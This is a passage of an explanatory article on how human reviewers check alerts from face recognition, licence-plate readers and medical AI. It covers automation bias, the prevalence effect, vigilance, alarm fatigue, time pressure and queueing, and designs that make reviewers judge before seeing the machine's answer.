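| Accurate, but participants did not know how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor, and participants knew how poor | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
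| Poor, but participants did not know how poor | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every accurate system improved people's accuracy, but people who used one still did worse than the system alone. In the first row, the system made 2 mistakes in 84 pairs and the average participant made about 14. At least 12 of those 14 came from overruling a correct answer, although the researchers had told participants exactly how accurate the system was. Participants also missed the system's mistakes. When it wrongly matched two different people, participants were on average 15 percentage points less accurate than people working without it, although this figure comes from only two pairs.

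Automation bias therefore describes only some of the participants' mistakes. They trusted the system too little on most pairs, where it was right, and too much on the few where it was wrong, because they could not tell the two apart. Telling them to trust it more would have led them to overrule fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones.

The poor system did not make people less accurate, even when nobody had warned them about it. Carragher and Hancock take this as a sign that people can roughly judge how reliable a system is. Participants did not follow the system blindly, but it may still have influenced them. When labels are right about half the time, leaning slightly towards them helps on some pairs and hurts on others, so average accuracy barely changes. Howard and colleagues also found little change in average accuracy, even though the criterion clearly shifted.

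The table doesn't show that software should decide on alerts without a reviewer, because it counts all pairs, including those the system called "different", which would never produce an alert. A reviewer of alerts sees only the pairs the system called "same", and without a reviewer every false alert among them leads to action. The reviewer can only reduce that number, but will also reject some correct alerts. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how many false alerts the reviewer catches and how much harm each one would do, and overall accuracy measures neither.

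In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) came closer to the conditions at a border, where few travellers carry someone else's passport. Only 16 of their 160 face pairs showed different people, and participants saw the real output of software that got every pair right. The researchers told them it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Anyone could have scored 100% by copying the software, but none of the 110 participants did. Among the 56 who answered a questionnaire about their trust in AI, those who trusted it more did not benefit more from the software's help. Because the software made no errors, the study can't show how well people catch software errors.

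### Why people and software confuse the same faces

A second check helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes. If a person wrongly accepted 1 in 50 pairs of strangers, and human and machine errors were unrelated, that person would also accept 1 in 50 of the software's false matches. Volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues accepted about 1 in 5 of the hardest false matches, ten times that hypothetical rate.

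The errors overlap because the software and the reviewer work from the same two pictures. If two strangers have similar eyes, noses and jaws, the software gives them a high score and the reviewer sees a strong resemblance. Bad lighting or ten years of ageing can make both miss that the pictures show the same person. The software also sends the reviewer only the closest lookalikes, so the reviewer never gets the easy pairs that people judge well.

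Carragher and Hancock compared the software's similarity scores with the accuracy of 383 unaided people on the same pairs of photographs. When both photographs showed the same person, participants were more accurate on pairs with higher scores (correlation 0.56). When the photographs showed different people, participants were less accurate on pairs with higher scores, but the correlation was weaker (−0.27). The software's score therefore accounts for about 31% of the variation in how hard the true matches are for people, but only about 7% for the mismatches. Mueller and colleagues found a similar pattern, but they used only 16 mismatches, so their result for those pairs was too uncertain to mean much.

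This is fairly good news for review, since false alerts are always mismatches. People can easily tell apart some pairs that the software confuses. For example, Mueller and colleagues mention that software could match two people who appear to be of different sexes. But the correlation covers all the mismatched pairs in the test, most of which the software scored well below its threshold. Reviewers of alerts see pairs at the top of the scale, and Edakoth and colleagues found that people did get worse in that range as the software's scores rose.

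Even when a machine's errors differ from people's, people may not correct them. A reviewer needs to see the error and be willing to act on it. In the experiment shown in the last two rows of the table, one system made its mistakes on pairs that 89% to 99% of earlier participants had judged correctly on their own. Carragher and Hancock expected people to correct these obvious errors and be more accurate than the system. But participants did about as well as the group whose system failed on the hardest pairs, and the system's wrong answers made them less accurate even on these easy pairs.

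Reviewers can add more when they use details the software ignored, such as the scars, marks and tattoos that Edakoth and colleagues mention. The scar that Dillon described to the detective was therefore worth checking, although a blurry picture might not have shown it.

### Scores, rank order and criminal records

Face recognition screens often show more than the faces being compared, such as each candidate's similarity score, rank or personal details. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested two of these features on 149 people recruited online. Participants compared a picture of an offender with three candidates and could choose one or none. The researchers had found all three candidates through reverse image searches, and all were presumably innocent.

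In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the offender on a seven-point scale, and the average rating was 4.2 for the candidate with 98, 3.6 for the one with 90 and 3.2 for the one with 84. But the scores did not change whom they accused. Of the 110 participants who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84.

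In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned descriptions to the three candidates. One had committed similar crimes, one was in prison at the time of this crime and one had served in the military. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with similar crimes, 26.2% the man in prison and 22.6% the former serviceman. About 22 people thus picked a man who could not have been there. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that participants noticed the mention of prison but not the dates.

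The study can't establish that a criminal record biases people more than a number does, because all the faces in the score task were white and all those in the record task were black. Most participants were white, and people tend to find faces of another race harder to compare, which may make them more susceptible to bias. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 14% passed a check on what they had seen, and the researchers kept the others in the analysis.

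The result for criminal records still matters for police work. A previous robbery may be a good reason to investigate someone, but it has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face. Police searches often use databases of mugshots, so many of the candidates will have some kind of record. A wrong choice is also hard to notice. In a line-up, police know that the fillers are innocent, so a witness who picks one has clearly made a mistake. A candidate list has no fillers, and whoever the reviewer picks becomes a suspect.

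The order in which software lists possible matches can sway experts. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues ran fingerprints through a police database and shuffled the results before giving them to working fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. They presumably thought the software had ranked that print highest.

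Similarity scores had less effect in a test modelled on SARI, the Italian police's face search system. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, showed 180 untrained people a face for five seconds and asked them to find it in lists of 50. Some saw a similarity percentage beside each face, some saw none, and some saw the percentages with an instruction to ignore them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions. Layout mattered more. People who saw several faces together in a grid were right 67% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw one face per screen and 56% for four in a column.

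The instruction to ignore the percentages did not improve accuracy. When each screen showed one face, the instruction led people to open the side-by-side comparison about 47 times during the test, compared with about 27 times for those who saw no percentages. With only 20 people in each combination of layout and instruction, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. SARI also ranks its candidates from most to least similar, so people could still see which face the software rated most similar if the percentages were hidden.

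An accurate score can also help. Mueller and colleagues showed one group the software's similarity score and another only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved about equally. But people who saw scores changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold, where the software is most likely to be wrong. People who saw only the verdict gained about the same amount of confidence on every pair. They were also more inclined to say "match", even before seeing the software's answer for a pair.

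Mueller and colleagues conclude that reviewers should always see the score, because verdicts without scores bias them towards accepting matches. In their comparison group, people who judged the same faces without a computer leaned towards "match" about as much as those who saw only verdicts, probably because 90% of the pairs were matches. So the scores seem to have made people more cautious, rather than the verdicts making them less cautious.

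The benefit depends on the score being low when the software is wrong. A false match just above the threshold has a relatively low score, which can warn the reviewer, but a very good lookalike gets a high score, which makes the error more convincing. The sergeant's report of a "93% match" to Dillon shows how badly this can go, especially when the reader mistakes a similarity score for a probability.

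### Untrained volunteers and working examiners

Most of these participants were members of the public who were paid a few pounds or dollars and knew no one would go to jail because of their answers. A trained officer with a real case might look longer and choose more carefully, so the exact error rates may not hold for any particular police force.

Many real users are also untrained, so the lack of training is less of a problem than it sounds. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches. Practice alone doesn't seem to make up for the lack of training. Besides the Australian passport officers, Mueller and colleagues list notaries and supermarket cashiers who did no better than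 novices at matching faces. German passport officers did better than novices in one study, but those with longer service did worse than their newer colleagues. One likely reason is that people in these jobs seldom find out whether they were right.

Specialist examiners are the exception, as the 20-point gap in the passport study suggests. But skill at comparing faces doesn't make someone immune to outside information. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2006 experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier decisions about the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a confirmed alibi. In another study, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected students.

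Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. They should make people more attentive, which may raise d′ if people had been careless before. They also move the criterion, in a direction that depends on the job. A border officer who fears letting in an impostor has reason to reject a doubtful match between a traveller and a passport, while a detective under pressure to solve a case has reason to accept one between a suspect and a video.

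Tests of working face examiners have mostly measured how well they compare faces unaided. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* draws on a study in which examiners used professional tools in their own laboratories, and on proficiency tests from 2018 and 2022 by ENFSI, a European network of forensic institutes. Much less is known about bias. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, its authors knew of no earlier research on whether details such as the severity of a crime or a colleague's opinion sway face recognition experts. The examiners in the passport study worked on lists of lookalikes chosen by software but saw no scores or ranking, so their 69% shows what trained people can do when most of the software's output is hidden. The fingerprint experiments give some reason to expect worse performance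 when that output is shown.

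## What do volume, rare errors and time pressure do to the check?

Most face-matching experiments show people as many mismatches as matches, in one short session with no deadline. Reviewers at work rarely get such a balanced mix. If 95% of their alerts are correct, they get used to approving them and may approve the false ones too, whereas if 95% are false, they may dismiss a real one out of habit. A system's precision therefore largely determines which mistake its reviewers will make. A control room can have both problems if its plate reader is usually right and its gun detector is usually wrong.

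### Why people miss rare things

People are worse at spotting something that seldom appears, even when it is just as visible. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and much of the research on it follows a 2005 paper on visual search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a typical experiment, in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 weapons were spread across 1,000 bags.

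The effect may be even stronger for items that almost never appear. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The two groups contained different items, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to see.

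Experts, too, can miss more errors when errors are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, a larger share than when six of them reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer.

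*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one. The average shift in criterion was very large (1.8 standard deviations), while sensitivity (d′) did not change consistently. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

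In these searches, the rare item is a weapon or a tumour. For someone reviewing alerts, it is whichever kind of alert is less common, so the same effect can push a reviewer towards approving or rejecting.

The shift can also be perfectly sensible. Suppose a reviewer wants to get as many alerts right as possible and considers both mistakes equally bad. Signal detection theory then gives the best criterion:

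best criterion = (1 ÷ d′) × ln(number of false alerts ÷ number of correct alerts)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When correct and false alerts are equally common, the result is zero. The table applies the formula to a reviewer with a d′ of 2.56, who would accept 90% of correct alerts and 10% of false ones at a criterion of zero.

| Correct alerts per 1,000 | Best criterion | Correct alerts rejected | False alerts accepted | False approval rate |
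|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | −1.79 | 1 | 7 | 70% |
| 900 | −0.86 | 15 | 34 | 34% |
| 500 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | +0.86 | 34 | 15 | 2% |
| 10 | +1.79 | 7 | 1 | 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling correct alerts from false ones in every row. Yet when 99% of alerts are correct, this conscientious reviewer accepts seven of the ten false ones. The reviewer judges 992 of the 1,000 alerts correctly, only two more than someone who approved everything.

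The more precise system, like a stricter threshold, still leaves innocent people better off. Wrongful actions fall from 50 in the middle row to 7 in the top row, although a balanced test of the same reviewer would have predicted only 1.

This result assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If the reviewer considers acting on a false alert nine times as bad as dismissing a correct one, that exactly offsets a precision of 90%, and the best criterion returns to zero. Reviewers may not weigh the mistakes this way if their supervisors mostly complain about suspects who got away.

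### When mismatched faces are rare

*Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (Papesh and Goldinger, 2014) tested the prevalence effect on faces in four experiments, using photographs taken a year and a half apart on average. Mueller and colleagues report that participants missed nearly 50% of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatched, and 25% when half were.

The effect persisted when participants could correct their answers, had to say how certain they were of each one, or could take a second look. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that in some other searches, people often miss rare targets because they answer too quickly, and can catch many of these mistakes if they get the chance. Someone who wrongly matches two faces seems more often to believe the answer. An "are you sure?" button would therefore do little for a face alert,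 though it might help a reviewer who had clicked too fast on a plate.

In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) tested how people check IDs when either fake or genuine ones are rare. In their first experiment, 24 people with at least a year's experience of checking identity cards and 54 people without it each judged 100 pairs of photographs. Mismatched pairs, representing fake IDs, made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the total. Participants were more likely to accept a fake ID when fakes were rare, and more likely to reject a genuine one when genuine IDs were rare.

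The professionals showed the same pattern as everyone else. This experiment had only about eight professionals for each mix, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage, but two further experiments also found no difference between professionals and others.

Not every study finds that rare mismatches make people less accurate. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 78 people judge whether pairs of faces matched, with advice from an AI system. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs, though participants did lean towards "match" when mismatches were rare. The test was weak because each block of 40 pairs contained only four mismatches at 10% and two at 5%. Kokje and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found no loss of accuracy. A meta-analysis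 in the thesis *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables* found no significant effect of how common mismatches were.

Feedback may explain much of the disagreement. Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether their answers were right, but participants in Kokje and colleagues' study and the two earlier studies got no such feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer made the shift in criterion considerably larger. People who are repeatedly told that their approvals are correct learn that approving is nearly always right.

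Without feedback, people can shift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which participants sorted items one at a time into categories. As one category became rarer, participants began to include items in it that they would earlier have left out. In searches for objects, withholding feedback mostly weakened or removed the usual shift rather than reversing it.

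Police reviewers seldom get feedback on every alert, so the largest laboratory effects probably overstate the problem for them. But the feedback they do get is lopsided, because they may hear within the hour that an alert they approved led officers to a stolen car, while they usually never learn whether they were right to reject one. Each alert also arrives with the machine's verdict, which is a strong hint about the mix of matches and mismatches. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw only the software's verdicts already leaned strongly towards "match" in the first quarter of the pairs.

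### Long watches and reliable machines

The prevalence effect can appear within minutes, but people also get worse over a long watch. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps as time went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

Research on vigilance applies only partly to alerts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An alert in a queue is more like the medical image, since a reviewer can look away for a moment and still examine it. An operator watching live video for guns that the detector failed to flag is closer to Mackworth's volunteers.

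The review *Understanding face matching* reports that people can get worse at spotting mismatches over a long session while their accuracy on matches stays largely stable. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of correct alerts throughout a shift, but the false approval rate rises from 10% to 20%. Sensitivity falls from 2.56 to about 2.12, and the criterion falls from zero to about −0.22. A supervisor who counted only missed suspects would see no change, although twice as many false alerts were getting through.

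People may also stop looking when a machine has a good record. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a mostly reliable automated aid. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than students working without it. Some also followed its wrong advice even though their instruments showed the correct information.

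Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine, arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. This is a problem for police work, because an officer who gets a plate alert may also be driving, listening to the radio and watching traffic.

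Trust in an AI can build up quickly. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann. Participants first completed a round in which the AI's answers were all correct, and they received feedback on their own performance. Afterwards they relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong.

Complacency and the prevalence effect both lead reviewers to approve false alerts, but in different ways. A reviewer influenced by the prevalence effect may study both faces and still accept a doubtful match because matches are so common, while a complacent reviewer barely looks at the faces. Larger pictures might help the first reviewer but would not help the second.

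### When most alerts are wrong

If most alerts are false, people start to ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be true. If they think one alarm in ten is real, they respond to roughly one in ten.

This compromise works badly unless people can tell which alarms to answer. Suppose 10 of 100 alarms are real and someone answers 10 at random. On average, they will answer one real alarm and nine false ones, and miss the other nine real ones. Even a quick look that sorts the alarms slightly better than chance would do better.

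Ignoring alerts and assuming all is well when there is no alert are separate habits. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens studied both in experiments with simulated drones, where people had to notice faults while doing other tasks. False alarms made participants less ready to act on an alert. When the system missed faults, participants devoted more of their attention to watching for faults themselves. An organisation that lowers its alert threshold to avoid missing anything may therefore lose some of the benefit, because the extra false alarms will make reviewers take each alert less seriously.

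Hospitals have had this problem for years with software that warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians typically override most of these alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues later found that primary-care clinicians were less likely to accept an alert when there were more alerts per patient and when more of the alerts were repeats.

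A doctor may correctly override an alert because they already know about the interaction and have decided that the drug is worth the risk, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily show carelessness. Like an approval rate, it means little unless someone knows which alerts were right. The link between the number of alerts and acceptance is also hard to interpret, because patients who trigger many alerts tend to be sicker and take more drugs, and their doctors may have better reasons to override.

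The hospital research suggests that reviewers may reject alerts because they no longer believe them or because they have too many to read. The right fix depends on the cause. Hiring more reviewers gives each of them fewer alerts, but if 95% of all alerts are false, 95% of those each reviewer sees will still be false.

Plate readers can also have this problem. In Roseville, where most alerts were misreads, the department's record of no wrongful stops does not show how many of the 416 correct alerts someone dismissed. Wrongly dismissed alerts are harder to find than wrongful stops, because a driver who gets away in a stolen car has no reason to complain.

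### Does haste make reviewers defer to the machine?

An experiment with 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, gives only limited support to the common explanation that automation bias occurs because people are in a hurry. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper, analyses the same data further, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

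The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the others.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common form of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. This happened equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 of 280 cases each.

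So time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, and half of them happened without it. But with only 38 cases, the true rate under time pressure could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the rate without it, assuming the cases were independent.

The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. This is the main evidence that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, and it is weak. The errors varied so much that a gap this large could easily arise by chance among 38 cases, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance. Across all the images, time pressure had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.19). With the AI's help, the average error was 11.7 points without a countdown and 12.2 with one.

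Time pressure increased how much the experts relied on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one, a statistically significant difference.

People relied on the AI more without reversing correct answers more often. This can happen because a slight increase in reliance changes the decision only in cases close to the 25% line, much as a "same person" label mostly affects borderline faces. Suppose an expert first estimates 20% and the AI says 40%. The expert's new estimate is 29.6% with a reliance of 0.48 and 30.8% with 0.54. If the first estimate was right, both new estimates are on the wrong side of the line.

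The false approval rate would be higher than 7%, because that figure is a share of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. But some of the 38 experts' answers might have changed even without the AI, because people are inconsistent when they estimate the same image two weeks apart. No group did the second round without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many.

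The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but when it came to whether a sample was above or below 25%, it was involved in 38 harmful reversals and 29 helpful ones. The experts mostly stuck to their first view, switching sides to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 cases.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study that found people depended more on automation when time was short and another that found they depended on it less. Both results are plausible, because accepting an answer is quicker than working it out, but considering advice also takes time, and a person in a hurry may skip it.

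Time pressure can also weaken a check when the reviewer doesn't know what the software decided and so can't defer to it. According to *Understanding face matching*, time pressure makes people worse at spotting mismatches in particular, which alone would raise the false approval rate.

People defer to machines even when they have plenty of time, so giving reviewers more time will not stop automation bias. Haste probably strengthens the tendency somewhat, and it makes the reviewer's own judgment less reliable. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of samples waiting rather than from a countdown on each one. The same is true of people who review alerts, and a long queue, unlike a ten-second timer in an experiment, can leave no time at all for some checks.

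### A queue with three times the alerts

Suppose one reviewer receives 20 plate alerts an hour. To check each one properly, the reviewer reads the plate in the picture, queries the database and compares the description of the car, which takes two and a half minutes. The checks take 50 minutes of every hour. Then the police add cameras or lengthen the hot list, and the reviewer gets 60 alerts an hour.

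Each hour's alerts now take 150 minutes to check. If the reviewer divides the time equally, each alert gets 60 seconds instead of the 150 it needs. That may be long enough to read the plate but not to query the database, so the reviewer would still catch misreads but miss outdated records.

Alternatively, the reviewer could check 24 alerts properly and only glance at the other 36. The result then depends on how the reviewer handles those 36 without a proper check. The table assumes that half of all alerts are correct and that a proper check correctly identifies 90% of the correct alerts and 90% of the incorrect ones.

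| Per hour | 20 alerts, all checked | 60 alerts, 36 approved unchecked | 60 alerts, 36 rejected unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper checks | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| False alerts accepted | 1 | about 19 | about 1 |
| Correct alerts rejected | 1 | about 1 | about 19 |

The number of alerts has tripled. If the reviewer approves the unchecked ones, the false approval rate rises from 10% to 64%, and there are about 19 times as many wrongful actions. This happens even if the reviewer doesn't trust the machine and is no worse at checking than before. If the reviewer rejects the unchecked alerts instead, innocent drivers are safe, but police lose nearly two-thirds of the wanted cars that the system found.

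Which of these happens may depend on details that nobody thought of as safety decisions. A shortage of time will mostly produce wrongful stops if software approves an alert automatically when a timer runs out, or if reviewers have to explain each rejection in writing but not each approval. It will mostly produce missed cars if an unanswered alert disappears from the screen.

A reviewer who does every check in full will fall behind. Over an eight-hour shift, 480 alerts arrive and the reviewer checks 192. Checking the remaining 288 would take another 12 hours, and by then most of the cars would have moved.

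Delays start well before the reviewer runs out of time, because alerts do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes the same time, queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

average wait = (share of time busy × minutes per check) ÷ (2 × share of time free)

At 10 alerts an hour, the reviewer is busy about 42% of the time, and an alert waits just under a minute on average. At 20, the average wait is about six minutes. At 23, the reviewer still has two and a half minutes free every hour, but the average wait is 29 minutes.

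An organisation that plans to keep its reviewers busy nearly all the time should therefore expect long queues, even if the reviewers seem to have enough total time for every alert. Long queues matter most for alerts about something that moves. In Brookfield, police stopped Amber Newell's car minutes after the camera flagged it, so a check that began six minutes after the alert might have come too late to prevent the stop. Three reviewers could handle 60 alerts an hour and each have ten minutes of the hour to spare, as the one reviewer did before. Roseville and London achieved their good records with light workloads, so the records do not show how well the same people would check 60 alerts an hour.

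## Does it help to make reviewers judge before they see the machine's answer?

Most alert screens show the reviewer the machine's answer, such as a plate number or the words "possible match", and ask them to confirm it. A click on "confirm" looks the same whether or not the reviewer examined the picture, and giving them more time doesn't change that. An alternative is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has entered something they could only get by looking at the picture.

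In judge-first review, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the system's answer. Linear sequential unmasking, a procedure from forensic science, makes examiners describe an unknown fingerprint or face before they see any candidate. Hiding similarity scores and shuffling candidate lists keeps reviewers from seeing which candidate the software ranked highest. Cognitive forcing is a broader term for interrupting quick acceptance of a machine's advice, for example by making people wait for it or ask for it.

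### Typing the plate

Suppose a dispatcher is checking a plate alert. The screen shows the photograph but not the camera's reading or the hot-list entry. The dispatcher types the characters, selects the state and marks anything unreadable. Software compares the result with the hot-list entry. If they differ, it prompts the dispatcher to type the plate again, without showing which character differed, because that would give away the answer. If they still differ, it rejects the alert.

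The table applies this check to cases from earlier sections, assuming a careful dispatcher and a photograph that shows what the plate showed.

| Case | What the dispatcher types | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: camera read a 3 as a 7 | Nothing, because the picture is too dark | No confirmation, so an officer has to read the plate on the car |
| Toledo: camera read a 7 as a 2 | 7 | Mismatch, alert rejected |
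| Morristown: camera read the letter O as a zero | O or zero | May repeat the camera's error |
| Plymouth: entry says 34 DTM, plate says 34 10 DTM | 34 10 DTM | Mismatch, but only if the software requires an exact match |
| Brookfield: police never cleared the entry | The plate in the entry | Match, alert passes |

A dispatcher who doesn't look at the photograph has nothing to type, so this check is much harder to rubber-stamp than a button. It also makes the dispatcher's errors more independent of the camera's. To approve a misread, the dispatcher has to make the same mistake as the camera.

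Suppose dispatchers had typed in Roseville's 1,011 misread plates before seeing the camera's readings. If they mistyped 1 plate in 50, and 1 in 10 of those errors matched the camera's, about two misreads would have gotten through. But dirt and tinted covers can fool people and cameras in the same way. If that happened with 1 misread in 20, about 50 more would have gotten through. These rates are invented, but they suggest that most of the remaining errors would come from plates that are hard for anyone to read. Software could reduce those errors by treating O and zero as uncertain and asking for a better look.

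The plate check doesn't detect stale records, so all 161 of the Los Angeles alerts for vehicles that were not stolen would have passed. The check could do harm if the screen then displayed "verified", since an officer might think somebody had checked the record too. Displaying "Plate confirmed, record not checked" would be safer.

The dispatcher could also enter the vehicle's type, make and colour before seeing the record. In Aurora, that would have meant comparing a minivan with a stolen motorcycle, and in Brookfield a Chevrolet with a Buick.

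All this depends on the dispatcher not knowing the wanted plate number. If an officer has already read the hit out over the radio, as happened in San Francisco, the dispatcher may see what they expect. An officer behind the car can make the same mistake, so ideally they should read the plate to dispatch before hearing the listed number.

### Describing the face or fingerprint first

Reviewers can't type out a face, as they could a string of characters, before seeing the software's answer. A reviewer who is sent one pair of faces as an alert knows the software matched them, even if the score is hidden. To hide the verdict, an organisation would have to mix in pairs the software had rejected, which would give the reviewer more work.

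Linear sequential unmasking tries to protect the examination of the evidence instead. An examiner who has seen a suspect's clear print may start to find its features in a smudged crime-scene mark. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an account that says the FBI laboratory later focused on a "linear approach" partly because circular reasoning had contributed to that error.

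To prevent this, the examiner records the features of the mark before seeing anyone's print. The procedure also limits how much the examiner can change that description afterwards, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that examiners should document any changes. For a face, the reviewer might first note the hairline, ears and any scars, and which parts of the picture are too poor to judge. A reviewer who did this with the Jacksonville Beach pictures might have noted whether the man's forehead was visible and, if so, whether it had a scar. Robert Dillon's scar would then have counted as evidence for or against a match, instead of being something to explain away.

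*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how Dutch police have built part of this into their fingerprint system. Examiners see the reference print only after they finish analysing the mark. The candidate list shows prints, file numbers and scores but no names, and examiners don't handle cases from their own region. Riemen manages the system for the Dutch police, and the paper doesn't test whether the workflow reduces errors.

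Two preregistered trials suggest that delaying information is not enough. In *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 people, most of them without experience, used a standard scale to rate a fictional sex offender's risk of reoffending. All of them learned that the correct result was below average, then said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same. Some also read details that the scale does not use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim.

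| When participants saw the irrelevant details | Share who departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
| After using the scale | 72% |

Nearly all of them deviated upwards. Withholding the details made a large difference, but delaying them made almost none. In the other trial, *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 people assessed a victim's statement. Background information did not affect their scores on four standard criteria, but it strongly biased their final judgement of the statement's credibility. Showing it later did not reduce this bias.

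Jeff Kukucka, who helped develop the expanded version of sequential unmasking, and Adele Quigley-McBride objected to the trial, arguing that the method would exclude irrelevant facts altogether rather than delay them. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that psychologists assessing offenders often can't avoid such facts, but agreed that their trial had left out other parts of the method, such as documenting changes.

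The trials are also an imperfect test of judge-first review, because participants filled in a scale first but did not commit to an overall judgement until they had seen everything. The trials still give a good reason never to show a face reviewer a candidate's criminal record. A psychologist has to read the whole file, but software can easily leave the record out of what a face reviewer sees.

### What cognitive forcing achieved

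Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people's quick acceptance of an AI's suggestions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of the cognitive forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion and explanation, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

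| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced the harm from bad AI advice, but people without any AI still did much better on the questions where that advice was bad. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging before seeing the AI's answer works better than waiting.

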